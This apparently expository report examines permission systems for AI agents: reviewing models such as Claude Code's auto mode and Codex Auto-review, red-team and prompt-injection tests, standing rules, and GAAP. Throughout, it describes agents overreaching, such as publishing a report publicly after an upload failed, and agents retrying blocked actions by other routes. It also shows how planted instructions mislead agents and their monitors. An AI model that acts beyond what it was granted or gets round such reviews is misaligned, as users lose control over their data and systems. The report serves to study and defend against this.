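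This result is consistent with the idea that selective prompts keep people alert, but it's weak evidence for it. The percentages fit groups of 50, in which case they represent 34, 31 and 29 people. A difference of three people is too small to establish that asking less often helped. The agent also sent only about five messages per participant, so even the group that approved every message saw far fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did badly. A longer study might find a larger difference.

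A user who sees only flagged messages also depends on the detector. The one in this study caught about 84% of the messages that disclosed something sensitive. If people recognised 68% of the leaks it showed them, they would catch 57% of all leaks, fewer than the 62% they would catch by reviewing everything. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the newer detector that caught 96%, the same calculation gives 65%. These figures are rough because the study measured whether each person recognised any leak, rather than how many. But they suggest that a detector that misses too many leaks can easily cancel out a modest gain in attention.

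## Can a second model approve actions in place of the user?

In Claude Code's auto mode, an Anthropic model decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise cause a permission prompt. The user usually gets a prompt only if the model blocks many actions. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment where testers refused 13.6% of them.

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 with the post *Auto mode for Claude Code*. According to *Permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, by November 2026 auto mode was the default in new versions on every plan for sessions opened in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for unattended runs started by a script. In unattended runs, Claude Code refuses any call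 that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

### Which actions the model reviews

Most calls never reach the reviewing model. Claude Code first applies any rule the user has written to allow, forbid or ask about an action. It then runs without review file reads and searches, which change nothing, and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control (software that records changes to a project). The model reviews the remaining calls, which are mainly shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

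Auto mode also ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any program, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the commands most able to do damage skip review.

This order makes sense for preventing leaks, because reading a password file doesn't send the password to anyone new, and a later call that would post it to a website still goes to review.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewing model to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results, because they could contain planted instructions. If a web page tells the agent to post the user's passwords to some address, the reviewing model receives the agent's call but not the page.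 Sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned is reason enough to block the call. The agent still reads the page, so a separate filter scans tool results and adds a warning when it finds something that looks like a planted instruction.

The drawback is that the reviewing model can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job using a number the user never gave, the model can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, but the model then did worse on cases of overreach. With only the tool calls, the model missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for because it couldn't see the request.

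### Two stages, and what follows a block

In the first stage of a review, the model is instructed to block when in doubt and answers yes or no with a single token. If the action passes, it runs immediately. If it is flagged, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Because this second stage can cancel a block but can't create one, adding it can only reduce false positives and increase misses.

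If the second stage upholds the block, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the refusal. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

Auto mode pauses after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In March, a run with no user present ended at this point. The current version instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

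After a false positive, the agent therefore usually retries instead of prompting the user. For example, auto mode blocks an agent from deleting all files that match a pattern in a shared temporary folder, even if all of those files belong to the agent. The agent can then delete its files by name, and the task takes slightly longer.

Some harmless actions have no substitute, though. If the user wants to send a file to a partner company's server and the second model blocks the transfer because it doesn't recognise the server, sending the file somewhere else won't help. The agent may explain the problem and wait, which interrupts the user after all, or leave that part of the task undone.

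Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through, as with the messages that agents rewrote under FlowSeal. This explains why Anthropic limits how many times an agent can be blocked before a person has to step in.

### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two stages together, from its own tests on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
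|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% (850) | 0.4% (40) |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 17% (about 9) |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Leaks allowed | 1.8% (18) | 5.7% (57) |

The counts are calculated from the percentages. One count isn't a whole number (6.6% of 52 is 3.4), so that rate may be an average over several runs.

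The second stage released 810 of the 850 harmless calls the first had flagged, or 95%. It also released 39 of the 982 leaks, or 4%. It was less reliable on overreach, where it released roughly one in nine of the harmful actions the first stage had caught.

These rates look good when applied to the first section's example of 1,000 calls, in which four of ten leaks got through and about 50 prompts were unnecessary. With both stages of auto mode, about four harmless calls would need a retry. On average, fewer than one of the ten leaks would get through if they resembled the synthetic ones, and about two would if they were as hard to recognise as the cases of overreach.

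The 17% is the least certain figure, because it is based on nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Those cases also leave out any overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

The synthetic leaks included web requests carrying sensitive data, code sent to untrusted servers and passwords hidden in web addresses. In each case the destination is suspicious. The shopping list from the first section goes to the right colleague but contains too much information, so a model could do well on this test and still approve sending it.

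Figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. One customer, the software company Gusto, found a block in about 10% of its sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective, but false positives alone could produce that number. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

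### Consent to something else

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Approval of one risky action also doesn't extend to the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

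A reviewing model that checks only whether an action matches the user's request can let an agent release private data. Suppose a user asks an agent to share test results with a contractor, and the file includes customers' email addresses. The user has approved the recipient and the file but may not know that the addresses are in it. The reviewing model would approve the action because the user asked for the file to be shared.

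The current rules require more specific consent. In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic says that many built-in blocks no longer apply if the user's message describes the exact action. The user can permit a force-push by asking the agent to force-push a particular branch, but not by asking it to clean up the repository, where the project's code is stored. Private details can be shared only if the user has authorised sharing those details with that recipient. For example, before the agent can put a customer's email address in a pull request, the user must have named both the address and who will receive it.

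Anthropic treats data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, more strictly. It instructs the model to block exfiltration whatever the user has said, so a user who wants it done must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents mistakes about consent where they could expose the most. It also makes false positives harder to fix, because the user has to add the destination to a trusted list and can't just tell the agent that it is safe.

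The "never approved" rule is an instruction to a model, so it applies only if the model recognises an action as exfiltration. A label check gives a firmer guarantee, provided that the labels and policy are right. Users can also replace the built-in rule in their settings, either deliberately or by leaving out the line that keeps the defaults.

### Apollo's attacks and the flagged sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find attacks that auto mode would miss. Anthropic then gave the reviewing model more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private. When Apollo tested attacks that Anthropic had no access to, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had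 worked from, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic published these rates without the number of attacks or the change in false positives, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall. Neither company has said who paid for the work. Apollo plans to run similar tests for other developers, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a difficulty with timing, though it reports no error rates. A model that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop many changes that would never have caused harm. If it waits until the agent runs or publishes the change, it makes fewer needless blocks but has fewer chances to prevent harm.

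Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic did this analysis itself, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious unintended harm would occur in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions per 10,000, making auto mode slightly worse. Users also chose their own modes, so those who turned on auto mode may have been doing different work.

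### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called Auto-review. Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default the agent can edit only certain folders and can't reach the network. When the agent requests permission to do something outside the sandbox, a reviewing model decides instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) is OpenAI's own account of using a second model to approve actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review, each of which would have prompted the user in manual mode. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

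Auto-review therefore denied 1% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions. Comparing either figure with Anthropic's 0.4% requires knowing how many of Anthropic's 10,000 calls would have skipped review and how many of OpenAI's seven denials were mistakes. In a separate sample, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials, since users sometimes approve requests they shouldn't.

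On synthetic cases, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate for injections rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included other attacks, such as deleting or altering data, but they consider most of the extra misses too minor to block.

The two companies disagree about what a reviewing model should receive. OpenAI's model gets relevant tool outputs, according to *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation. The model can therefore check whether a job number came from a search, but text planted in those outputs can reach it too. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the model into approving commands.

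OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewing model that can approve even high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation. After a denial, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry is also reviewed. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

### The commissioned injection test

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios on both products, ten times each. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. The results below are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

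| Agent | No permission checks | With a reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The percentages for Codex correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts without auto-review and 42 in 720 with it, so auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI's miss rate for injections is much lower because OpenAI tested the reviewing model's own decisions, whereas Trajectory Labs tested whether the whole attack succeeded.

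The zero for Claude Code is much weaker evidence about its reviewing model. Almost no attacks succeeded even without permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, so even with no successes, the true share of similar scenarios in which an attack could succeed might still be as high as 4%.

The comparison between the companies has other limits. The attackers developed their scenarios against an older Claude model. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

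The software developer Simon Willison responded on his blog that he wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, he described an independent researcher's report of prompt injections that had succeeded against auto mode.

An attack test can evaluate a reviewing model only on the calls an agent proposes. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by asking a safeguard directly about calls that the agent never made. For each task in AgentDojo, it generates calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't, then records which the safeguard would allow. If the user asks an agent to update a rent payment, for example, the test includes both the correct update and one that redirects a different payment to a stranger.

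To score leakage, Sharma and colleagues weight each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. A safeguard that blocked nine needless reads but allowed one needless payment would have a leakage score of 27/36, or 75%, although it stopped nine of the ten calls. A separate score gives the share of necessary calls that a safeguard allows. Across five safeguards, including auto mode, they found that neither the number of successful attacks nor the number of completed tasks predicted leakage. The leakage score also depended on which model made the decisions, and could change when the team asked the same questions again.

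### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published error rates for auto mode. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, describes its study as the first independent evaluation of the system.

The test used 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how clearly the user named the target, how many items the wording could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. In one, the user says their stale job for a certain ticket "could use attention", and the system also holds similar jobs that the user has no authority over. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered. Another AI model then judged each of the 253 changes the agent attempted, and agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50.

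| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Only actions the model reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The rows differ because auto mode doesn't send every kind of change for review. But the model also allowed most of the unauthorised actions it did review.

Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which an agent went too far, whereas almost every request in the stress test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A miss rate is an average over easy and hard cases, so it depends on how many of each a test contains. For example, a model that missed 10% of clear violations and 80% of ambiguous ones would have a miss rate of 17% if a tenth of the violations were ambiguous, and 80% if all of them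 were. The mix of cases also affects the false positive rate. Most real tool calls are obviously harmless, but in the stress test even an authorised deletion looked much like an unauthorised one.

The model was also stricter with high-risk requests than with low-risk ones. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks.

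These tests used the spring 2026 version of auto mode. Anthropic has since changed the default reviewing model and added many rules, so current rates could be quite different. The study also didn't cover leaks of private data. Its findings are most relevant to privacy when a request is ambiguous, such as "send Ana the usual documents". The reviewing model would have to work out which documents the user meant before it could tell whether the agent had sent too many.

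### Showing the model what a command does

Even a clear request can lead to harm if the command's text doesn't reveal its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same cleanup command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. A reviewing model then receives a short report of what changed, which protected files the command read and where it tried to send data. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

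One test used 102 tasks with hidden harm, each paired with a harmless task that looked the same. Claude Code's auto mode let harm through in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless ones. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer, those rates fell to 6.9% and 2.0%. On 682 broader coding tasks, the share with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Wu and colleagues designed Caper and extended the hidden-harm test themselves. They also ran auto mode with a small OpenAI model as its reviewer instead of Anthropic's model, so the actual product's error rates may differ. But Caper used the same OpenAI model, so its improvement over auto mode can't be due to a stronger reviewer.

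When Caper's reviewer ran outside Claude Code without the report of effects, harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. The reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks because it couldn't distinguish them from the dangerous ones. With the report, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones.

Caper can undo changes to files, but it can't take back an email once the recipient's server has received it. To protect private data, it has to block the email before it leaves the isolated copy and show the attempt to the reviewing model. The model must then decide whether the recipient should have the data, and it may not have enough information to do so if the user never said.

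## Can users decide in advance with standing rules?

A reviewing model can't enforce a boundary that the user has never stated. A standing rule lets the user state one in advance. The user decides once whether the agent may take a certain kind of action, must ask first, or may not take it, and the system applies that decision every time. For example, a user who has forbidden the agent to send passport numbers gets no prompts about sending them, so they can't approve one by mistake.

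In August 2026, Ting Yan compared standing rules with two other designs in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than either alternative, mainly because most participants used their rules to tell the agent to ask them.

### One simulated day, three designs

Yan recruited people in the United States through an online testing service, excluded software industry workers, and analysed the results of 113 participants. Each participant supervised the same scripted assistant through a day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. The participant's instructions required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride.

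The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant proposed to call the airport, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, read the user's bank transactions, and read their private messages.

The always-confirm group got a prompt for every action. In the model review group, an AI model passed ten actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach, and ran the rest. It had made these decisions before the study, so they were the same for everyone. The standing rules group chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran without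 a prompt.

| | Always-confirm | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about required actions | 11 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than always-confirm, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The gap with model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the required actions in every group.

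The rules removed seven of the 18 prompts but hardly saved any time. Participants spent about half a minute setting them, and the remaining saving of 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. On a second day with the same rules, the same people might have saved about 45 seconds, since they wouldn't have had to set the rules again.

Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, then recruited more people and put them all in the standing rules group, which grew from 16 to 35. Adding these recruits, who may have differed from the original participants, doesn't explain the rules' poor result. In the original random sample, the rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than always-confirm.

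The study also had no ethics review, because Yan had no access to an institutional review board. Participants gave informed consent. The simulation didn't touch any real accounts, which protected participants but also meant that approving a bad action had no real consequences for them.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

The 35 people in the standing rules group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Each person faced seven overreach actions, for a total of 245. The "ask" rules turned 199 of these into prompts, and participants approved 133. The "allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, and the "never" rules blocked 31. Users had explicitly approved nine out of ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

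Broad categories are part of the reason people avoided firmer rules. A single rule for spending had to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "allow" would let the assistant buy the unwanted pass, and "never" would leave the user without a ride. Across the group, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. In the private information category, though, both actions were overreach, and a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking any required ones. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't know what the assistant would propose, so keeping the decision open was reasonable.

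The high approval rate among participants with standing rules is harder to explain. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% under always-confirm and 46% under model review. Some of this is a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which left the more permissive people to answer.

Selection can't explain all of it, however. Counting everyone in the group, including those with "never" rules, 19 of 35 people (54%) let the assistant read their private messages, either by approving a prompt or through an "allow" rule, compared with 35% under always-confirm. Yan's data can't show why, but perhaps people who have set rules assume that any action they are asked to approve has already passed some kind of check.

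The model review group's results also test whether people refuse more when prompts are rarer and more often about a real problem. Overreach accounted for 7 of this group's 10 prompts, compared with 7 of 18 for the always-confirm group, yet the model review group approved slightly more of it. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause approval fatigue, so fewer prompts could still help in a longer session.

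Participants didn't always stick to their stated preferences either. Before the simulated day, they judged eight example actions. The "ask" rules later produced 56 prompts about overreach that matched an example the participant had marked "never", and participants approved 24 of these prompts. They still felt as much in control as people in the other groups.

Approving an action that goes beyond the user's request isn't necessarily a mistake, because the user may welcome it. All 31 people with standing rules who got a prompt about calling the airport approved the call. Most of this overreach also isn't a leak. An assistant that reads bank transactions, for example, hasn't yet sent them to anyone. The public post about travelling comes closest to a leak, because it reveals to strangers that the user is away from home. Participants approved it 21% of the time under always-confirm, 30% under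 model review, and 48% when an "ask" rule produced the prompt.

### Why these users refused more than the coding testers

The always-confirm group refused 59.6% of overreach, and Anthropic's coding testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two studies gave people very different decisions to make, so this difference doesn't show that people without software backgrounds are more careful than professional testers.

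More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were overreach, which gave participants a reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also had a reason, but the coding testers did not. Yan's prompts described every action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, while the testers had to work out what a command would do. Yan's participants also had only to supervise the assistant, whereas the prompts interrupted the testers' coding work.

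Yan's participants also had the advantage of first judging examples that closely resembled the overreach they were about to see. Several of those examples included an explicit statement that the user hadn't asked for the action. Someone might also refuse a $25 lounge pass just to save money, without noticing any overreach.

### Matching tools to rules

Yan decided by hand which rule covered each scripted action. A real product has to match rules to tools that weren't known in advance, so Yan also built a classifier. A language model reads a tool's name, description and input format, then labels the tool with the kinds of consequence it can have, such as spending money or deleting something.

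To measure errors, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action and applied it to 120 tools that three people had already labelled. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan changed the system to ask the user whenever the classifier was unsure, the share of covered tools that got through without review fell to 11%, but the share of other tools that faced an unnecessary prompt or block rose to 7%. The remaining misses were mostly tools that the classifier had labelled wrongly with high confidence.

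The fall to 11% assumes that users refuse the extra prompts. If they approved two-thirds of them, as the standing rules group did with overreach, the final miss rate would be about 13%, and users would still see all the extra unnecessary prompts. These percentages also count tools rather than calls, so one mislabelled tool that an agent uses every day could matter more than several it rarely uses.

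The classifier doesn't use the contents of a call, so a rule at this level can't let the agent email a card number to an airline but block it from emailing one to a stranger.

### Rules that allow too much

Many users create rules while the agent is working, by choosing an option not to be asked again, rather than before it starts. Suppose a programmer keeps getting prompts for permission to run a Python test. The obvious fix is to allow every command that starts with "python", but that rule would also let the agent run a Python program that reads the user's passwords and uploads them, without asking first.

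Anthropic reports that in June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule allowing shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that can run almost any code, but it doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission; in the second, about half did.

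At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed prompts altogether or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. Standing rules show how much users had permitted, but not how many leaks followed. The broadest rules take effect again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

Commercial agents could offer narrower rules than these. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 academic proposals for setting permissions user by user with five commercial agents. They found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the proposals and the commercial agents.

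### One permission for each item and recipient

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system from April 2026 that saves a separate permission for each combination of private item and recipient. GAAP keeps private data in a database that the model can't read. The model has access only to the names of the items, such as "date of birth", and writes a program that uses those names to carry out the task.

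GAAP uses information-flow control to work out which items could reach which outside party at each step of the program. Before a call runs, GAAP checks for a saved permission for every item and recipient involved. If one is missing, it asks the user a specific question, such as whether to share the contents of a named file with a particular email address. It saves the answer unless the user allows the disclosure just once.

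Suppose the user asks the agent to check in for a flight. GAAP prompts the user for permission to share their date of birth and rewards number with the airline. At the next check-in with the same airline, it prompts only for items the airline hasn't received before, such as a new confirmation number. If the agent tries to send the date of birth to anyone else, the saved permission doesn't apply and GAAP prompts the user again.

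A service can also send back a private item it received. The airline's confirmation might contain the passport number the agent sent earlier, and the agent might then forward the confirmation to a friend. GAAP logs every disclosure, so even if the user asks for the confirmation in a separate task weeks later, GAAP treats it as possibly containing the passport number.

These questions depend on descriptions of each outside service, which people have to write and check. A description might specify that an email's recipient is the address it goes to. Stanley and colleagues explain that without this description, GAAP would have to ask whether to share all the user's files with everyone the email service can reach. A user who said yes would create a rule as broad as the ones for Python.

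The team ran GAAP on 20 tasks, such as ordering food and scheduling a meeting. GAAP made 85 permission requests when the team erased saved permissions after each task, and 55 when the team kept them. Because it can group several requests into one prompt, the user would have seen 58 prompts in the first case and 39 in the second. Even the lower figure is about two prompts per task, though it should keep falling as the user repeats tasks with the same services.

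GAAP completed 76.0% of these tasks, compared with 81.0% for an agent with no protection. On AgentDojo, GAAP completed 64.6% and the unprotected agent 80.1%. CaMeL, an earlier system in which the model also writes a program, scored the same as GAAP on AgentDojo when it had only one attempt at the program. The loss may therefore come mostly from having to write a program rather than from the permissions.

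In tests with three prompt injection attacks, GAAP didn't disclose any private data against the user's permissions. One attack told the agent to put the user's social security number wherever a phone number belonged. Conseca, a system in which a model writes the rules, asked the user about five times over the whole set of tasks, far less often than GAAP, but it didn't stop this attack in either of the two tasks where the attack could work.

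Stanley and colleagues counted GAAP's questions but didn't test how well people answer them. If a user approves an attacker's request, GAAP releases the data. It also saves the answer, so one careless approval can authorise the same disclosure repeatedly until the user revokes it.

A permission that specifies only the item and the recipient also leaves out the purpose of the disclosure. Once a user lets a shop have their postal address for a delivery, GAAP's saved permission also covers a support request that may not need the address, as in Dong and colleagues' example. Asking again for each purpose would prevent this but would add more prompts.

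### What a repeated "yes" means

A system could also propose rules based on the user's behaviour. Yan suggests that if someone keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule allowing messages to that recipient, for the user to confirm. This rule would be narrower than one for all messages, but it relies on the earlier approvals reflecting what the user wanted.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found reasons to doubt this. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of those 107 had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to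 deliver some work and didn't read anything the agent produced.

The system can't distinguish those approvals from considered ones, so a rule based on them would turn a brief lapse in attention into a lasting policy. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that repeated approval alone shouldn't count as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision in future. Asking the user to confirm the rule helps only if they read that prompt more carefully than the ones before it.

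A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. If someone refuses to let an agent open a password file, a system that saves the refusal has to infer whether the person objects to that one command or to any approach that needs the password.

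Some boundaries may be firm enough to set in advance. In the survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But these were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and Yan's participants often approved what they had earlier said they would never allow. Another 22% of those surveyed refused to give blanket permission and preferred a prompt each time, so they would not welcome any saved rule.

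### Predicting the user's answer

A system could instead try to predict what the user would say, which would let it handle requests that no rule covers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested this with decisions from 203 people. They imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share a given piece of data with a given tool, such as a social security number with a tax service. Each time, they could answer "always" or "never", or answer yes or no for that occasion and be asked again next time.

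When the task needed the data, users chose to be prompted again in more than half of their answers. That is a smaller share than the 81% of rules set to "ask" in Yan's study, perhaps because it is easier to commit to a rule about one item and one tool than about all spending. The studies differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that narrower rules would settle more decisions.

The predictor combined two methods. A language model received the user's earlier decisions and details such as their age and trust in AI. A separate program found people with similar histories and recommended what those people had chosen. The researchers tested the combination on 7,563 "always" and "never" answers from 181 of the participants, holding back the questions whose answers it had to predict.

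The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. A program that always shared the data would have been right 69% of the time, because most of the answers were "always". The paper counts sharing as the positive result, so the predictor would have overridden 15.2% of the user's refusals (the false positive rate) and refused 14.8% of the requests the user approved (the false negative rate). Out of 1,000 such requests, it would share data against the user's wishes about 47 times and withhold data the user would have shared about 103 times.

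Letting the predictor act only when it is confident reduces errors but leaves more prompts for the user. At the strictest setting the researchers report, the combined method decided only 25.9% of requests and got 94.4% of those right. Out of 1,000 requests, it would make about 15 mistakes and leave 741 for the user to answer.

Those figures leave out every case where someone wanted to be prompted again instead of giving a lasting answer, and these cases are probably harder to predict. People also disagreed most about items such as account passwords and passport documents, and least about items such as music listening history. The predictor may therefore save prompts mainly where a mistake would do little harm.

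The predictor also does poorly for new users, because it has no earlier decisions to learn from. Its accuracy for them was 66.9%, slightly worse than always sharing. Decisions from one to four tasks raised it to 77.7%.

A questionnaire at the start is unlikely to fill the gap. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models the background of 1,000 real people from five studies, including the one on agent permissions, and had the models predict each person's privacy choices without showing them any earlier choices. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the answers when given the person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, only about four points more than the 36.3% it matched without any background. These scores aren't comparable with the 85.1%, because most questions had four or five possible answers. People's general statements about privacy often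 predicted their choices less well than their experience with AI did, because many people shared data despite their stated concerns.

Even a perfect predictor of a user's choices would copy the user's mistakes. Participants in the agent permissions study sometimes saw requests for data that the task didn't need. When they wrongly believed the task needed it, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those answers would share the data too, without a prompt that might have made the user reconsider.

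## Under what conditions could both kinds of error fall together?

A detector that asks about fewer calls than always-confirm will produce fewer unnecessary prompts. It can also reduce missed leaks, but only if users refuse enough of the leaks it flags to make up for those it doesn't flag. A small model can show how much more careful users must become.

### A model of both errors

Suppose an agent makes *L* calls that would leak private data and *H* harmless calls. A detector flags a share *s* of the leaks and a share *f* of the harmless calls, and the user gets a prompt about each flagged call. The user refuses a flagged leak with probability *c*. The system stops a leak only if the detector flags it and the user refuses it, so on average

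missed leaks = *L*(1 − *sc*)

unnecessary prompts = *Hf*.

This is the first section's formula with *s* in place of 1 − *m* and *c* in place of 1 − *a*. The model leaves out calls such as a flight booking, where the user should decide whether to release a card number and will often agree, so prompting them is neither kind of error.

Now suppose a new design replaces an old one. Unnecessary prompts fall if the new *f* is lower, and missed leaks fall if the new product *sc* is higher. Always-confirm flags everything, so its *s* and *f* are both 1. If its users refuse a share *c₀* of leaks, and users of the new design refuse a share *c₁* of the leaks they are asked about, the new design misses fewer leaks when

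*s* > *c₀*/*c₁*.

For example, if people refuse leaks half as often when asked to confirm every action as when asked about only flagged ones, a detector has to flag more than half of all leaks to prevent more of them than always-confirm does.

### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

Many detectors give each call a score for how suspicious it looks, then flag every call above a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps all the old flags and adds new ones, usually on both leaks and harmless calls, so *s* and *f* rise together.

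Axelsson made this point about software that searches computer records for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). A detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *s* against *f* for every threshold. It runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything, which in permission design correspond to never-ask and always-confirm policies.

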